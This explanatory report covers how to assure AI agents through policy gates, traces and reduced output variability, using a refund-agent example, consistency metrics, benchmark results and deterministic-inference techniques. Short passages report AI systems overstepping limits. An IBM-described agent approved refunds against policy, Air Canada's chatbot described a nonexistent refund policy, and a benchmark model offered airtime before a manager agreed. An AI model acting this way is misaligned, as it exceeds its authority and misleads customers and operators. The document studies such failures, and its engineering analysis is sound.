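# Built-in controls, traceability and reduced variability as ways to assure AI systems

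## What it means to assure an AI system by building controls into it

To assure an AI system is to give people justified grounds for relying on it for a stated use. The term came from accountancy and later spread to cyber security and quality management, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024). The department distinguishes trust from justified trust, which rests on reliable evidence. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise defines assurance as the grounds for justified confidence in a claim, wording it took from an international standard. In the current edition of that standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the grounds consist of relevant evidence and an argument connecting it to the claim.

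Evidence for assuring an AI system can come from examining its outputs, but people who borrow from manufacturing and safety engineering look instead at how developers build the system and how operators run it. They recommend three measures. The first is built-in controls, which are parts of the system or its process that prevent, detect or correct failures while the system runs. The second is traceability, the ability to reconstruct from records what produced an output or action and who authorised it. The third is reducing variability, meaning differences between outputs for the same task across runs, wordings or configurations. A configuration is the exact combination of model version, prompt, tools, settings and data in use.

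### How a language model produces text, and what an agent is

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The software around it draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose the text is a customer's refund request followed by the word "Decision", and the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.90, "deny" 0.08 and everything else 0.02. If a hundred customers sent exactly that request, about eight would get a reply that starts with a denial. Because every later token depends on the earlier ones, the rest of the reply would tend to justify the denial.

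Operators can reduce the randomness in how a model samples its output. Results still differ because the input is rarely constant. For example, two customers may describe the same broken kettle in different words, or a search may return a different document. The supplier may also update the model.

An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with software tools to complete a task. For example, a retailer might use an agent to handle 10,000 refund requests a month. For each request, the agent interprets the customer's message, looks up the order, retrieves the refund policy, decides whether to grant the refund, and then either calls the payment tool or sends a refusal. The policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, up to the price paid. Small error rates add up over these five steps. If each step goes right 99.8% of the time, and the steps fail independently, the agent handles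 0.998⁵ ≈ 99% of requests correctly and gets about 100 wrong each month.

Amazon Web Services' customer-service software now includes AI agents that predict returns and process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). Customer-service AI has also made mistakes with refunds. Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, described an agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own, according to DigitalToday, citing CNBC. She blamed unexpected situations interacting with automated decisions, not a technical defect. Fortune reported that Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist.

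### Inspecting outputs and designing the process

The retailer could look for bad decisions after the fact. If 100 of 10,000 decisions each month are wrong and staff recheck 300 at random, they will find three of the wrong ones on average and miss the other 97. In about one month in twenty they will find none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the time they find a mistake, the money has already been paid. Checking more decisions would catch more mistakes, but the agent would go on making the same ones the next month. The retailer could instead change the process so that fewer bad decisions arise, for example by building the payment tool so that it cannot pay more than the price of the order. The two approaches overlap, since a check that runs on every decision before payment is both an inspection and a control.

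Makers of drugs and medical devices faced the same problem decades ago. In its *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation* (1987), the US Food and Drug Administration told them that "quality cannot be inspected or tested into the finished product" and that they had to design and build it in. The agency explained that some tests destroy the product, and that testing a sample from a sterilised load cannot prove that the other units are sterile. In one case, a visual inspection missed a defective weld in an infant warmer, which then failed. Only destructive testing or expensive equipment could have revealed the defect.

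The agency therefore asked manufacturers to validate the process by running it repeatedly, including under worst-case conditions, and measuring how much the runs differed. They were to validate it again after any change that could affect the product. The agency still expected testing of finished products to play a major role in nearly all cases. A 2011 guidance replaced the 1987 text and extends validation over a product's whole life, from process design to commercial production.

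### Shewhart, Deming and safety engineering

The statistical part of this thinking began in the American telephone industry. Around 1920, Western Electric, which made equipment for the Bell System, learned that repeatedly adjusting a manufacturing process could make its output more variable, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's entry *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008). For example, suppose each unit misses the target by an independent random amount with variance σ², and after every unit an operator shifts the setting by the size of the miss in the opposite direction. The next unit then has its own random error plus a correction for the previous unit's unrelated error, so the variance doubles to 2σ².

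The company gave Walter Shewhart, a physicist, the job of working out when to intervene. NIST's *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?* dates his answer, a memorandum with a sketch of the first control chart, to 16 May 1924. Even this work began with inspection, since the memorandum, which Hunter reprints in *The First Control Chart*, responded to a superior who wanted a better form of inspection report. Shewhart's *Quality Control Charts* (1926) starts from the premise that a manufacturer cannot make all units identical, however carefully it defines the procedure.

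A control chart plots a measurement in time order, with a line at the average and limits three standard deviations above and below it. Shewhart attributed the scatter inside the limits to chance causes that belong to the process. A point outside them suggests an assignable cause, which someone should find and remove. The refund agent is expected to fail on 100 of 10,000 requests. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10, so the limits are near 70 and 130. If failures come in clusters, the limits should be wider. Under the narrower limits, a month with 150 wrong decisions gives the retailer reason to look for an assignable cause. A month with 115 is within the normal range, and the retailer would have to change the process to bring the usual 100 down.

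Shewhart also held that nobody can predict the future output of a process that is out of statistical control. The idea that lower variability makes tests predictive comes from this, though he required variation to be stable, not necessarily small. For example, if an agent consistently gets 1% of refunds wrong, its overall error rate is predictable even though nobody can tell which requests will fail.

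W. Edwards Deming lectured on Shewhart's methods in Japan in 1950 and later turned them into advice for managers. In his principles, as published by the Deming Institute, he tells managers to stop depending on mass inspection. He also tells them to drop slogans that demand zero defects, because most causes of low quality lie in the system, beyond the workers' control. A line in a prompt that tells an agent never to make mistakes looks a lot like such a slogan, though the comparison is loose because a prompt does change what a model produces.

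Safety engineers care less about scatter around an average than about the rare failure that does great harm. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt the established methods of reliability engineering to AI. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways a system can fail, with the causes of each, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that could prevent or limit it. A failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system then turns each incident in use into a repair, and engineers compare the failure record before and after. For risk, the three researchers give a simple approximation:

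R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

Here P is the probability that the system breaks a rule, and E is the average severity when it does. If 99 of the retailer's 100 wrong decisions cost $40 each and one costs $40,000, that one accounts for about nine-tenths of the loss. A retailer that only counted wrong decisions would not notice that one of them caused most of the loss. Engineers still dispute how far such methods apply to general-purpose AI.

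### What each measure should do

A control should stop or repair a failure before it does harm. One kind is the policy gate, a component outside the model that allows, blocks or escalates each proposed action. Pan and colleagues want every tool call, credential request, state change and outgoing message to pass through a gate that the agent cannot disable or alter. They accept training and written procedures as guidance for the agent, but not as the control. They advise specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while giving the agent no more authority than an untrusted account.

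Traceability should make failures explainable and countable. A trace is the ordered record of an agent's inputs, model calls, tool calls and results in one run. It doesn't prevent failures by itself; staff have to use it to find and repair their causes. To calculate a failure rate, staff also need a record of exposure, the amount of use in which failures could have occurred, such as requests, tool calls or miles. The rate is failures divided by exposure. Pan and colleagues give an example from self-driving cars tested in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Zoox's rate was about seven times as high: 0.593 per 1,000 miles, compared with 0.083 for Waymo.

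Lower variability should make a test a better guide to later behaviour. Suppose 500 of the retailer's monthly requests concern gifts that someone else bought. If the agent mishandles gifts in 10% of runs, about 50 customers a month get a wrong decision, but a tester who tries one such request has a 90% chance of seeing no error. If the agent treats every gift request alike, one test indicates how it will handle all 500.

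The drawback of consistency is that an agent which is consistently wrong about gifts is wrong 500 times. Consistency is the degree to which repeated runs of one task give the same outcome. Researchers measure it separately from correctness, which is the agreement of an output with a trusted reference or with the task's actual requirement. When several components or copies fail on the same input, often for the same reason, engineers call it a common-mode failure. A retailer that runs twenty identical copies of its agent should expect them to share their mistakes. Consistency on the day of the test also does not protect against drift, which is change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour that can make earlier test results invalid.

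These are claimed effects. Pan and colleagues favour checked information, governed memory and limits on an agent's actions. They call these sound engineering practices but concede that no one has yet quantified their effect on reliability in the field.

### The three parts of a reliability claim

Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. The statement "The refund agent is reliable" includes none of these, so no one can check it yet.

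The definition of failure has to cover unacceptable processes as well as wrong outcomes. An agent that works out the right refund by opening another customer's file has failed. The operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions that the claim covers, including expected changes and attacks. The evidence comes from tests before release and from monitoring and incident analysis afterwards. It holds only while the operating conditions stay materially the same. When the retailer changes the prompt, the model or the policy document, it has to record the change and retest whatever the change affects.

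A usable claim for the refund agent might be that, over a month, no more than 50 in 10,000 requests end in a decision that breaks the written policy, a payment of the wrong amount or a disclosure of someone else's data. The claim would apply to requests in English about orders under $500, handled with a named model version, prompt and set of tools. A test on 2,000 past requests and a monthly audit of live ones would support it.

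Pan and colleagues would count it as a success when an agent recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. That seems right for refunds, but an agent that passed on all 10,000 requests would have a perfect record by that measure. The retailer's claim therefore also needs a limit on referrals.

### Four failures of the refund agent

A customer asks for a refund on a $40 order, and the agent calls the payment tool with $4,000. A policy gate that compares each proposed payment with the order record blocks the refund, regardless of why the agent chose that amount. Better records of the agent's actions would document the loss but not prevent it.

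In May someone restores an old copy of the refund policy by mistake, and the agent starts to refund clearance goods, which the current policy excludes. Every amount matches its order, so the gate lets the payments through. The finance team notices in June. If the traces include the version of the policy that the agent retrieved, staff can find the cause, list every refund that depended on the old copy and calculate their share of the month's requests. Without that record, someone has to reopen 10,000 cases to get the same information.

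Another customer writes 33 days after buying a lamp and 29 days after receiving it. The policy counts from delivery, but in some runs the agent counts from purchase, so the same request succeeds seven times in ten. The retailer can use a few lines of ordinary code for the calculation instead of the model. Testers can then check the date rule once and rely on the result until someone changes the code or the data it uses.

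The last failure gets past all three measures. The written policy gives every buyer 30 days, but the law where the retailer sells gives buyers of faulty goods longer. A customer reports a faulty kettle on day 45, and the agent refuses. The gate lets the refusal through because it matches the policy. The trace is complete, every repeated run gives the same refusal, and an auditor who scores decisions against the written policy marks this one correct. The records help only after someone else has spotted the error, when staff can use them to find the other customers the agent turned away. The FDA described a similar failure in a physical product in 1987. A manufacturer's heart valves were fracturing in patients although they met every specification for material and dimensions. Machining had left microscopic scratches on the wire supports, which led to metal fatigue, and no specification covered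 the scratches. The agency thought fatigue tests under simulated conditions of use could have caught the problem. For the retailer, the equivalent would be to have someone compare the policy with the customers' legal rights.

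## How much AI outputs vary, and why a stable answer can be wrong

The refund agent that turned away the customer with the faulty kettle would do so on every run, so a retailer needs to measure consistency and correctness separately.

### Outcome consistency and pass^k

To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each task several times and calculates p, the share of runs that succeed. A pass-or-fail result has variance p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. The task's score is one minus the variance as a fraction of that maximum:

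1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

The agent's score is the average of its scores on all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if every run ends the same way, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. A task the agent always fails scores 1, just like a task it always gets right.

The formula comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Their first version mistakenly gave zero to every task whose runs did not all have the same result. They explain the correction on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the new scores. Even the corrected formula scores an agent too high when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but five runs cannot split evenly, and its expected score is 0.2.

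The other common measure, pass^k, does penalise failure. It is the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks, for example that k customers who send the same request all get the right result. For a single task with independent runs, it equals p^k, where p is the probability that one run succeeds, but according to *ReliabilityBench* (2026), real runs are often not independent. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits a programmer who can generate several attempts and keep one that works, but a customer asking for a refund gets only one decision.

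Testers usually run a task more than k times and consider every possible set of k runs. Suppose five of six runs succeed. Of the 15 possible sets of four runs, 5 contain only successes, so pass^4 is 33%. All 15 contain at least one success, so pass@4 is 100%.

### Two systems with the same failure rate

System A succeeds 90% of the time on every task. System B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never on the rest.

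| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 10% | 10% |
| Outcome consistency | (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 | 1 |
| pass^5 | 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 1 − 0.1⁵ ≈ 99.999% | 90% |

A tester who runs each task once will see about 90% success from both systems and cannot tell them apart. The overall success rate is also not enough to calculate pass^5. Raising 0.9 to the fifth power gives the right pass^5 for System A but a figure 31 points too low for System B, because pass^5 has to be calculated for each task and then averaged.

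Rabanser and colleagues prefer failures that fall on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, since developers can debug those tasks or put guardrails around them. If System B is a refund agent that fails only on gift purchases, the retailer can prevent the failures by sending those refund requests to its staff. But until someone discovers the pattern, System B fails the same customers every time they ask, whereas a customer whom System A wrongly refuses has a 90% chance of success on a second try.

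Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use.

### Whether the agent takes the same steps

An agent can take different actions in two runs and still reach the same result, which matters to an auditor who has to check what it did. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure trajectory consistency, in two ways. The first compares how often each type of action occurs in each pair of runs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The second compares the order of the actions by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer sequence. Both scores are one minus the average difference.

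Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, retrieves the policy and pays. In a second run, it retrieves the policy, looks up the order and pays. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so the first score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other means replacing two of the three steps, so the second score is 1 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33.

Real agents show a milder version of this gap. Across the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker, scores range from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for their order. A smaller experiment had a different result for order. In 1,140 runs of 19 tasks by six models, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but varied the arguments, the details passed to each tool. Only the choice and order of tools predicted success, and the paper calls the variation in arguments benign. Such variation can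 hardly be benign in a payment tool, where the argument is the amount of money.

Taking consistent steps across repeated runs is some evidence that an agent's answer is right. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which covers 8,000 runs by four models, reports accuracy of 82–87% on tasks where an agent used at most two different action sequences, compared with 41–65% where it used four or more. The pattern reversed on hard tasks. In 52 of the 61 cases where a model worked consistently on a hard task, its answer was marked wrong. Some of these were not real errors, but the paper attributes about 70% to agents that had settled on a wrong answer.

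### Fifteen models, from early 2024 to mid-2026

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University published their study in February 2026 and revised it for ICML, a machine-learning conference. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks. The first was the 165 questions in the validation set of GAIA, which require web browsing, working with files and reasoning over several steps. The second came from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, including refunds. They used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

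Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, since temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. Results still varied, for reasons such as rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic. The researchers also gave the agents five paraphrases of each task, changed the format of the tools and data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

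Accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which the researchers define as the average of scores for consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the quality of the agent's confidence estimates. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 completed 60.3% of the τ-bench airline tasks with an outcome consistency of 0.795, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Its successor, GPT-5.5, completed 79.5% with a consistency of 0.829, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

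The scale may partly explain the slow progress. The weakest agent on the tracker has an accuracy of 16.7% but a reliability score of 0.69, and the highest score is 0.87. Because scores start so high, even a large improvement in behaviour would raise them only a little.

The agents handled tool failures better than changes in wording, and most lost little accuracy when tools failed. The researchers measured sensitivity to wording by dividing accuracy on the paraphrased instructions by accuracy on the originals, capping the result at 1. Princeton's *Benchmark* reports scores from 0.66 to 1.00 on GAIA, so rephrasing the questions cut the most sensitive agent's accuracy by about a third. Most of the newer models handled paraphrases well on τ-bench. The researchers suggest that its customer-service tasks leave an agent fewer ways to go wrong, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question may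 start an entirely different web search.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem. Another explanation is that the formula can give a high score to an agent that usually fails. An agent's outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², where a is its overall accuracy, because the average of squares is at least the square of the average. An agent that is right half the time can therefore score as low as 0, while one that is right 12.9% of the time must score at least 0.55. In Princeton's results for GAIA, an agent with 12.9% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as the most accurate agent, which is right 79.2% of the time.

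Unless they are always right, two models can have the same accuracy and fail in different ways, as Systems A and B do. One objection to measuring consistency separately is that a good enough model would also be consistent, so tracking accuracy is enough. Rabanser and colleagues accept this only for a model that is always right.

The researchers also list the study's limitations. They used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and ran each with only one agent framework. Others could reasonably choose different metrics or weights. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in products that use a higher setting. A language model judged whether agents broke rules, and its errors affect those results. In that part of the study, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench for every model, including the newest.

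### Newer models

AI companies have since replaced even the newest models in the Princeton study, and other researchers have run the newer models repeatedly on very different work. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 50 tasks in *cua-speedrun* (2026) involve operating a computer, and the tasks in *OpenGameEval* (2026) involve programming inside a game engine. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated workplaces where other models played their coworkers.

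| Model and tasks | Runs compared | One run succeeds | All succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, simple questions | 4 | 97.8% | 97.5% | 97.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, simple questions | 4 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, simple questions | 4 | 68.7% | 52.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, computer tasks | 5 | 87.2% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Fable 5, game programming | 5 | 65.5% | 48.8% | 80.4% |
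| GPT-6.2 Astra, workplace tasks | 3 | 68.2% | 50.0% | 84.0% |

On the simple questions and the computer tasks, OpenAI's models behave almost like System B. GPT-6 Astra passed 42 of the 50 computer tasks in all five runs, two others in four runs, and the remaining six in none. Thirty of its 32 failed runs were on those six tasks, and its outcome consistency comes to 0.97, so a tester would learn very little by running it again. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, varied far more than the large ones on the simple questions, so the Princeton finding about smaller models does not hold everywhere.

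Results varied again on the workplace tasks, even for GPT-6.2 Astra. In one task it played a programming director at a television station after a network broadcast had displaced a local show. It met every requirement in one of three runs, but in the other two it offered an advertiser replacement airtime before the sales manager had agreed. Barres and colleagues found 32 tasks that the model solved in some runs but not in others. In half of those tasks, it did something the task forbade in at least one failing run.

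These percentages don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of the models they used for selection had answered wrongly, and Barres and colleagues selected their tasks in a similar way. The gap between the success rates for one run and for all runs is more informative than the success rates themselves.

Kelly and colleagues also tested the effect of wording by arranging their questions in families of four that require the same skill but differ in names, layout or other surface details. GPT-6.2 Astra answered all four questions correctly in all four runs for 92.4% of families, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so for 73.7%. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

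Success on one version of a question did little to predict success on another. If failures on the four versions were unrelated, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon would have made no errors in 77.4% of question families, but it made none in 80.5%. The retailer's test of one gift request may therefore not show how the agent will treat another, even if the agent answers the first one identically every time.

### Eight versions of one classifier

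An AI system's total score can stay the same even when its results on individual tasks change. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 of 555 business tasks in each of two rounds, but 30 tasks had a different result the second time, 15 changing from pass to fail and 15 from fail to pass.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) looked for the same effect in a task that a government department might give to AI. She had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, assign one of 21 policy topics to each of 1,200 questions that members of parliament had asked the UK prime minister between 1997 and 2008. Her reference was the existing set of labels by human coders from the Comparative Agendas Project. The sample included up to 60 questions from each topic so that rare topics were represented.

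Yorke compared eight configurations that an organisation might reasonably choose. Her default ran the model at temperature zero and gave it full descriptions of the topics, a coding rule and six worked examples. The others made changes such as removing the examples, asking the model for its reasoning before the label, stating the historical period or naming the speaker's party.

Accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 70.3% across configurations, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But the configurations disagreed on the labels for 291 of the 1,199 questions with complete results (24.3%). One was a 2006 question about a refuge for women facing violence from their partners, which was close to running out of money. Five configurations agreed with the human coders on law and crime, while three chose social welfare. Both labels are defensible, but the choice determines which topic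 Parliament seems to have been discussing.

To find out how much of this was chance, Yorke ran the default configuration five times. On average, two runs differed on 2.78% of labels, and 5.42% of questions changed label at least once. The other configurations differed from the default on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels, so changing the configuration seems to matter more than rerunning it. The comparison is imperfect because she did the repeats about five months after the main experiment, and OpenAI may have updated the model in between.

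The same five topics were the most common under every configuration, but under three configurations international affairs overtook government operations as the largest topic. This never happened in the five unchanged runs.

### Why dropping disputed cases raises accuracy

An organisation might treat agreement as a sign of quality and keep only the questions on which all eight configurations gave the same label. When Yorke did this, the accuracy of the default configuration rose from 69.6% to 79.0% without any change to its labels.

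By her counts, all eight configurations agreed on 908 questions. Their shared label matched the human coding on 717 of these (79.0%) and differed from it on the other 191. On the 291 disputed questions, the default configuration matched the human coders only about 118 times (41%). Excluding the disputed questions therefore raises average accuracy without correcting any labels.

The higher figure applies to the 908 questions, but the department still has to classify the other 291. The filter also changes the mix of topics. For example, it removed half of the questions about public lands.

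Disagreement among the configurations identified difficult questions, so sending disputed cases to a person would have some value. But the default configuration differed from the human coders on about 364 questions, and all eight configurations agreed on 191 of those. Reviewing only disputed cases would therefore miss more than half of the default configuration's apparent errors, and a majority vote among the eight would not have changed any of the 191 labels.

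Yorke also tried a confidence score, flagging any output for human review if the model's probability for a topic code was below 0.99. In the default configuration, this rule flagged 36.0% of outputs, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6%. When the model reasoned before answering, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and accuracy among the rest was 68.7%, almost the same as with no filter. This shows that a threshold can stop working when someone changes the prompt. It does not prove that reasoning makes a model overconfident, because the method may have read the probability before the model had reached its final answer.

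### Shared errors and faulty references

The eight configurations agreed so often partly because they all used the same model, GPT-4o, and they also shared its errors. They produced 480 labels for the 60 questions about public lands, and 440 of these differed from the human coding, most often because the model chose international affairs. This is a common-mode failure, and adding more configurations of GPT-4o would be unlikely to expose it.

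Using models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors either. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on families of questions, each containing different versions of a question. In one family, about spatial reasoning, 15 of the models failed the same version. That version accounted for 78 failed runs, and the other three versions together for 11. Across all the families, failures clustered on particular questions more than chance would explain.

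Finding a stable error therefore requires a reference from outside the models, and references can be wrong too. Yorke treats the human labels as judgements, so some of the 191 unanimous disagreements may be the coders' mistakes. Measuring consistency would not reveal such mistakes, because an agent wrongly marked as failing in every run counts as perfectly consistent. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 faulty airline tasks from τ-bench, accuracy rose significantly across the models, but consistency did not reliably improve.

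## Making the same input give the same output

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, so the same request should get the same reply. In practice the replies often differ, as Rabanser's team and Yorke found when they repeated their runs. A major cause is rounding error that depends on how busy the server is. Engineers can remove this dependence, but the model then usually runs more slowly.

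### How a busy server changes a reply

Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after every operation, as Horace He explains in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). A computer that keeps three significant digits stores the sum of 1,230 and 23.4 as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4.

Rounding makes the order of addition matter. Suppose the same three-digit computer adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, whose exact sum is 1,012. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000 at every step, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair still gives 1,000, but the second gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

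A graphics processor (GPU) runs a model's arithmetic as a series of small programs called kernels, many of which compute long sums. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how a kernel divides each sum among the GPU's cores. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two cores. When a request is processed alone, each core adds two of its four numbers, and the kernel then combines the two results. A batch of four requests has enough work for each core to take whole requests, so a single core adds all four of a request's numbers in order. With the numbers above, the same request would total 1,010 when processed alone and 1,000 in a batch of four.

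The batch changes constantly because new requests join and finished ones leave between tokens. A customer who sends the same request twice therefore gets different rounding errors depending on how many other people are using the service.

He shows that the differing outputs are not caused by GPU cores working in parallel and finishing in a different order each time, as many engineers had thought. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time, and the kernels that normally generate text do not depend on which core finishes first. If every customer sent the same requests at the same moments, the server would repeat all its replies.

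Rounding errors are tiny and rarely change which token scores highest. They matter when two tokens are almost tied, which is more likely to happen at some point in a long reply. After one token changes, the model continues from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then repeated them at six per second so that they shared batches. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none matched after it.

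He's own test used a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. He asked it to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are right, so this difference is harmless, but a near-tie between approving and denying a refund could cause harm.

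### Kernels that always add in the same order

He's solution is batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Three operations in a language model need them because they involve sums: normalisation, which rescales the numbers between layers; matrix multiplication; and attention, which combines information from earlier tokens.

For normalisation, one core always adds up a whole row, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle. For matrix multiplication, the engineer divides the work the same way for every batch. He estimates that this reduces speed by about 20% compared with NVIDIA's standard library. Gond and colleagues measured a larger drop on one multiplication from Llama-3.1-8B, where peak speed was 63% lower.

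Attention is harder because the sum covers all the earlier tokens, and a long conversation is slow to process unless several cores share the work. Standard software splits the tokens into as many pieces as it needs to keep the cores busy. It might divide 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250, then choose a different number when the server is busier. Horace He instead fixes the size of the pieces, which gives three of 256 tokens and one of 232, so the boundaries stay the same whatever else the server is doing.

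With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. To measure the slowdown, He ran the smaller Qwen3-8B on one GPU with vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. Generating 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with standard kernels, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after an improvement to attention.

The developers of SGLang, another open-source serving program, adopted the kernels within weeks. In 50 trials with Qwen3-8B, one prompt had produced up to 18 different outputs, and the new mode reduced this to one, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). It took 34% longer on average with the two faster of its three versions of attention. The developers recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

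SGLang can also repeat a reply at temperatures above zero. To draw a random token, it can add random noise to the model's scores and take the highest total:

token = the i that maximises ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number. The software generates the random numbers from a seed, a starting value that the user can set. The same seed always gives the same random numbers, so if the scores are also the same, the software picks the same token. An operator can therefore let replies vary and still reproduce any one of them.

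### Checking afterwards or filling the batch

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one needs a deterministic reply. In a test by Gond and colleagues with 11 simultaneous requests to Llama-3.1-8B, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second in its normal mode, but only about 415 when one request needed a deterministic reply.

The LLM-42 system generates tokens with the standard kernels and checks them afterwards. It relies on most kernels adding every row in the same way as long as the batch size stays the same. After generating a block of tokens, LLM-42 feeds them back through the same model in a batch of fixed size and computes which token should have come at each position. This is fast because the model can process known tokens in parallel. If the first pass produced A, B, C, D and the check gives A, B, X, the user receives A, B, X. LLM-42 discards C and D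 and continues from X. It also replaces the intermediate results stored during the first pass, since small errors in them could affect later tokens.

Checking larger blocks takes less time per token, but a mismatch means recomputing more tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B on an H100 GPU and 12 chat requests per second, LLM-42 had to recompute 6.8% of tokens with blocks of 32 and 46.4% with blocks of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks small blocks from several requests together. In the test with 11 requests, it generated 911 tokens per second, close to SGLang's normal speed.

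CoRun, built by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the batch size fixed from the start. It processes each new prompt alone, then generates replies in a batch of 256 places, filling any empty ones with dummy tokens. Zhao and colleagues report 15–324% more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The padding wastes computation when the server has few requests. With only one active request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant kernels when the batch had more than 64 places. It suits large test runs, while LLM-42 suits a live service where few requests need repeatable replies.

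The evidence that CoRun gives the same reply to the same prompt is a short test and a proof that holds under stated assumptions. In the test, the researchers ran 32 prompts per model, each alone and in a batch of 32, and got identical tokens and probabilities. But they generated at most eight tokens per prompt, so the test could miss differences that appear later, as in the Feynman replies, which first differed at the 103rd token.

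| Method and who measured it | Model and hardware | Workload | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM, Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B, one GPU of unspecified type | 1,000 replies of 90–110 tokens | 62% more time |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, LMSYS | Qwen3-8B, one H200 | 256 requests, 1,024 to 8,192 tokens in and out | 34% more time on average |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 | 4,096 requests in each of eight workloads | 24–36% less throughput |
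| LLM-42 with one deterministic request, Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 | 11 simultaneous requests | 2% less throughput |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode, Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-235B, unspecified GPUs | 300 requests sampled from Azure traffic | 235% more time |
| CoRun, Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3, unspecified GPUs | 300 requests per workload | 15–324% more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode |

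The two SGLang measurements are closer than they look, because taking 34% longer means about 26% less throughput. The slowdown is much larger for Qwen3-235B, where standard vLLM finished the Azure requests in 37 seconds and its batch-invariant mode took about 124. Overheads measured on 8-billion-parameter models may therefore be a poor guide to the overheads of large models.

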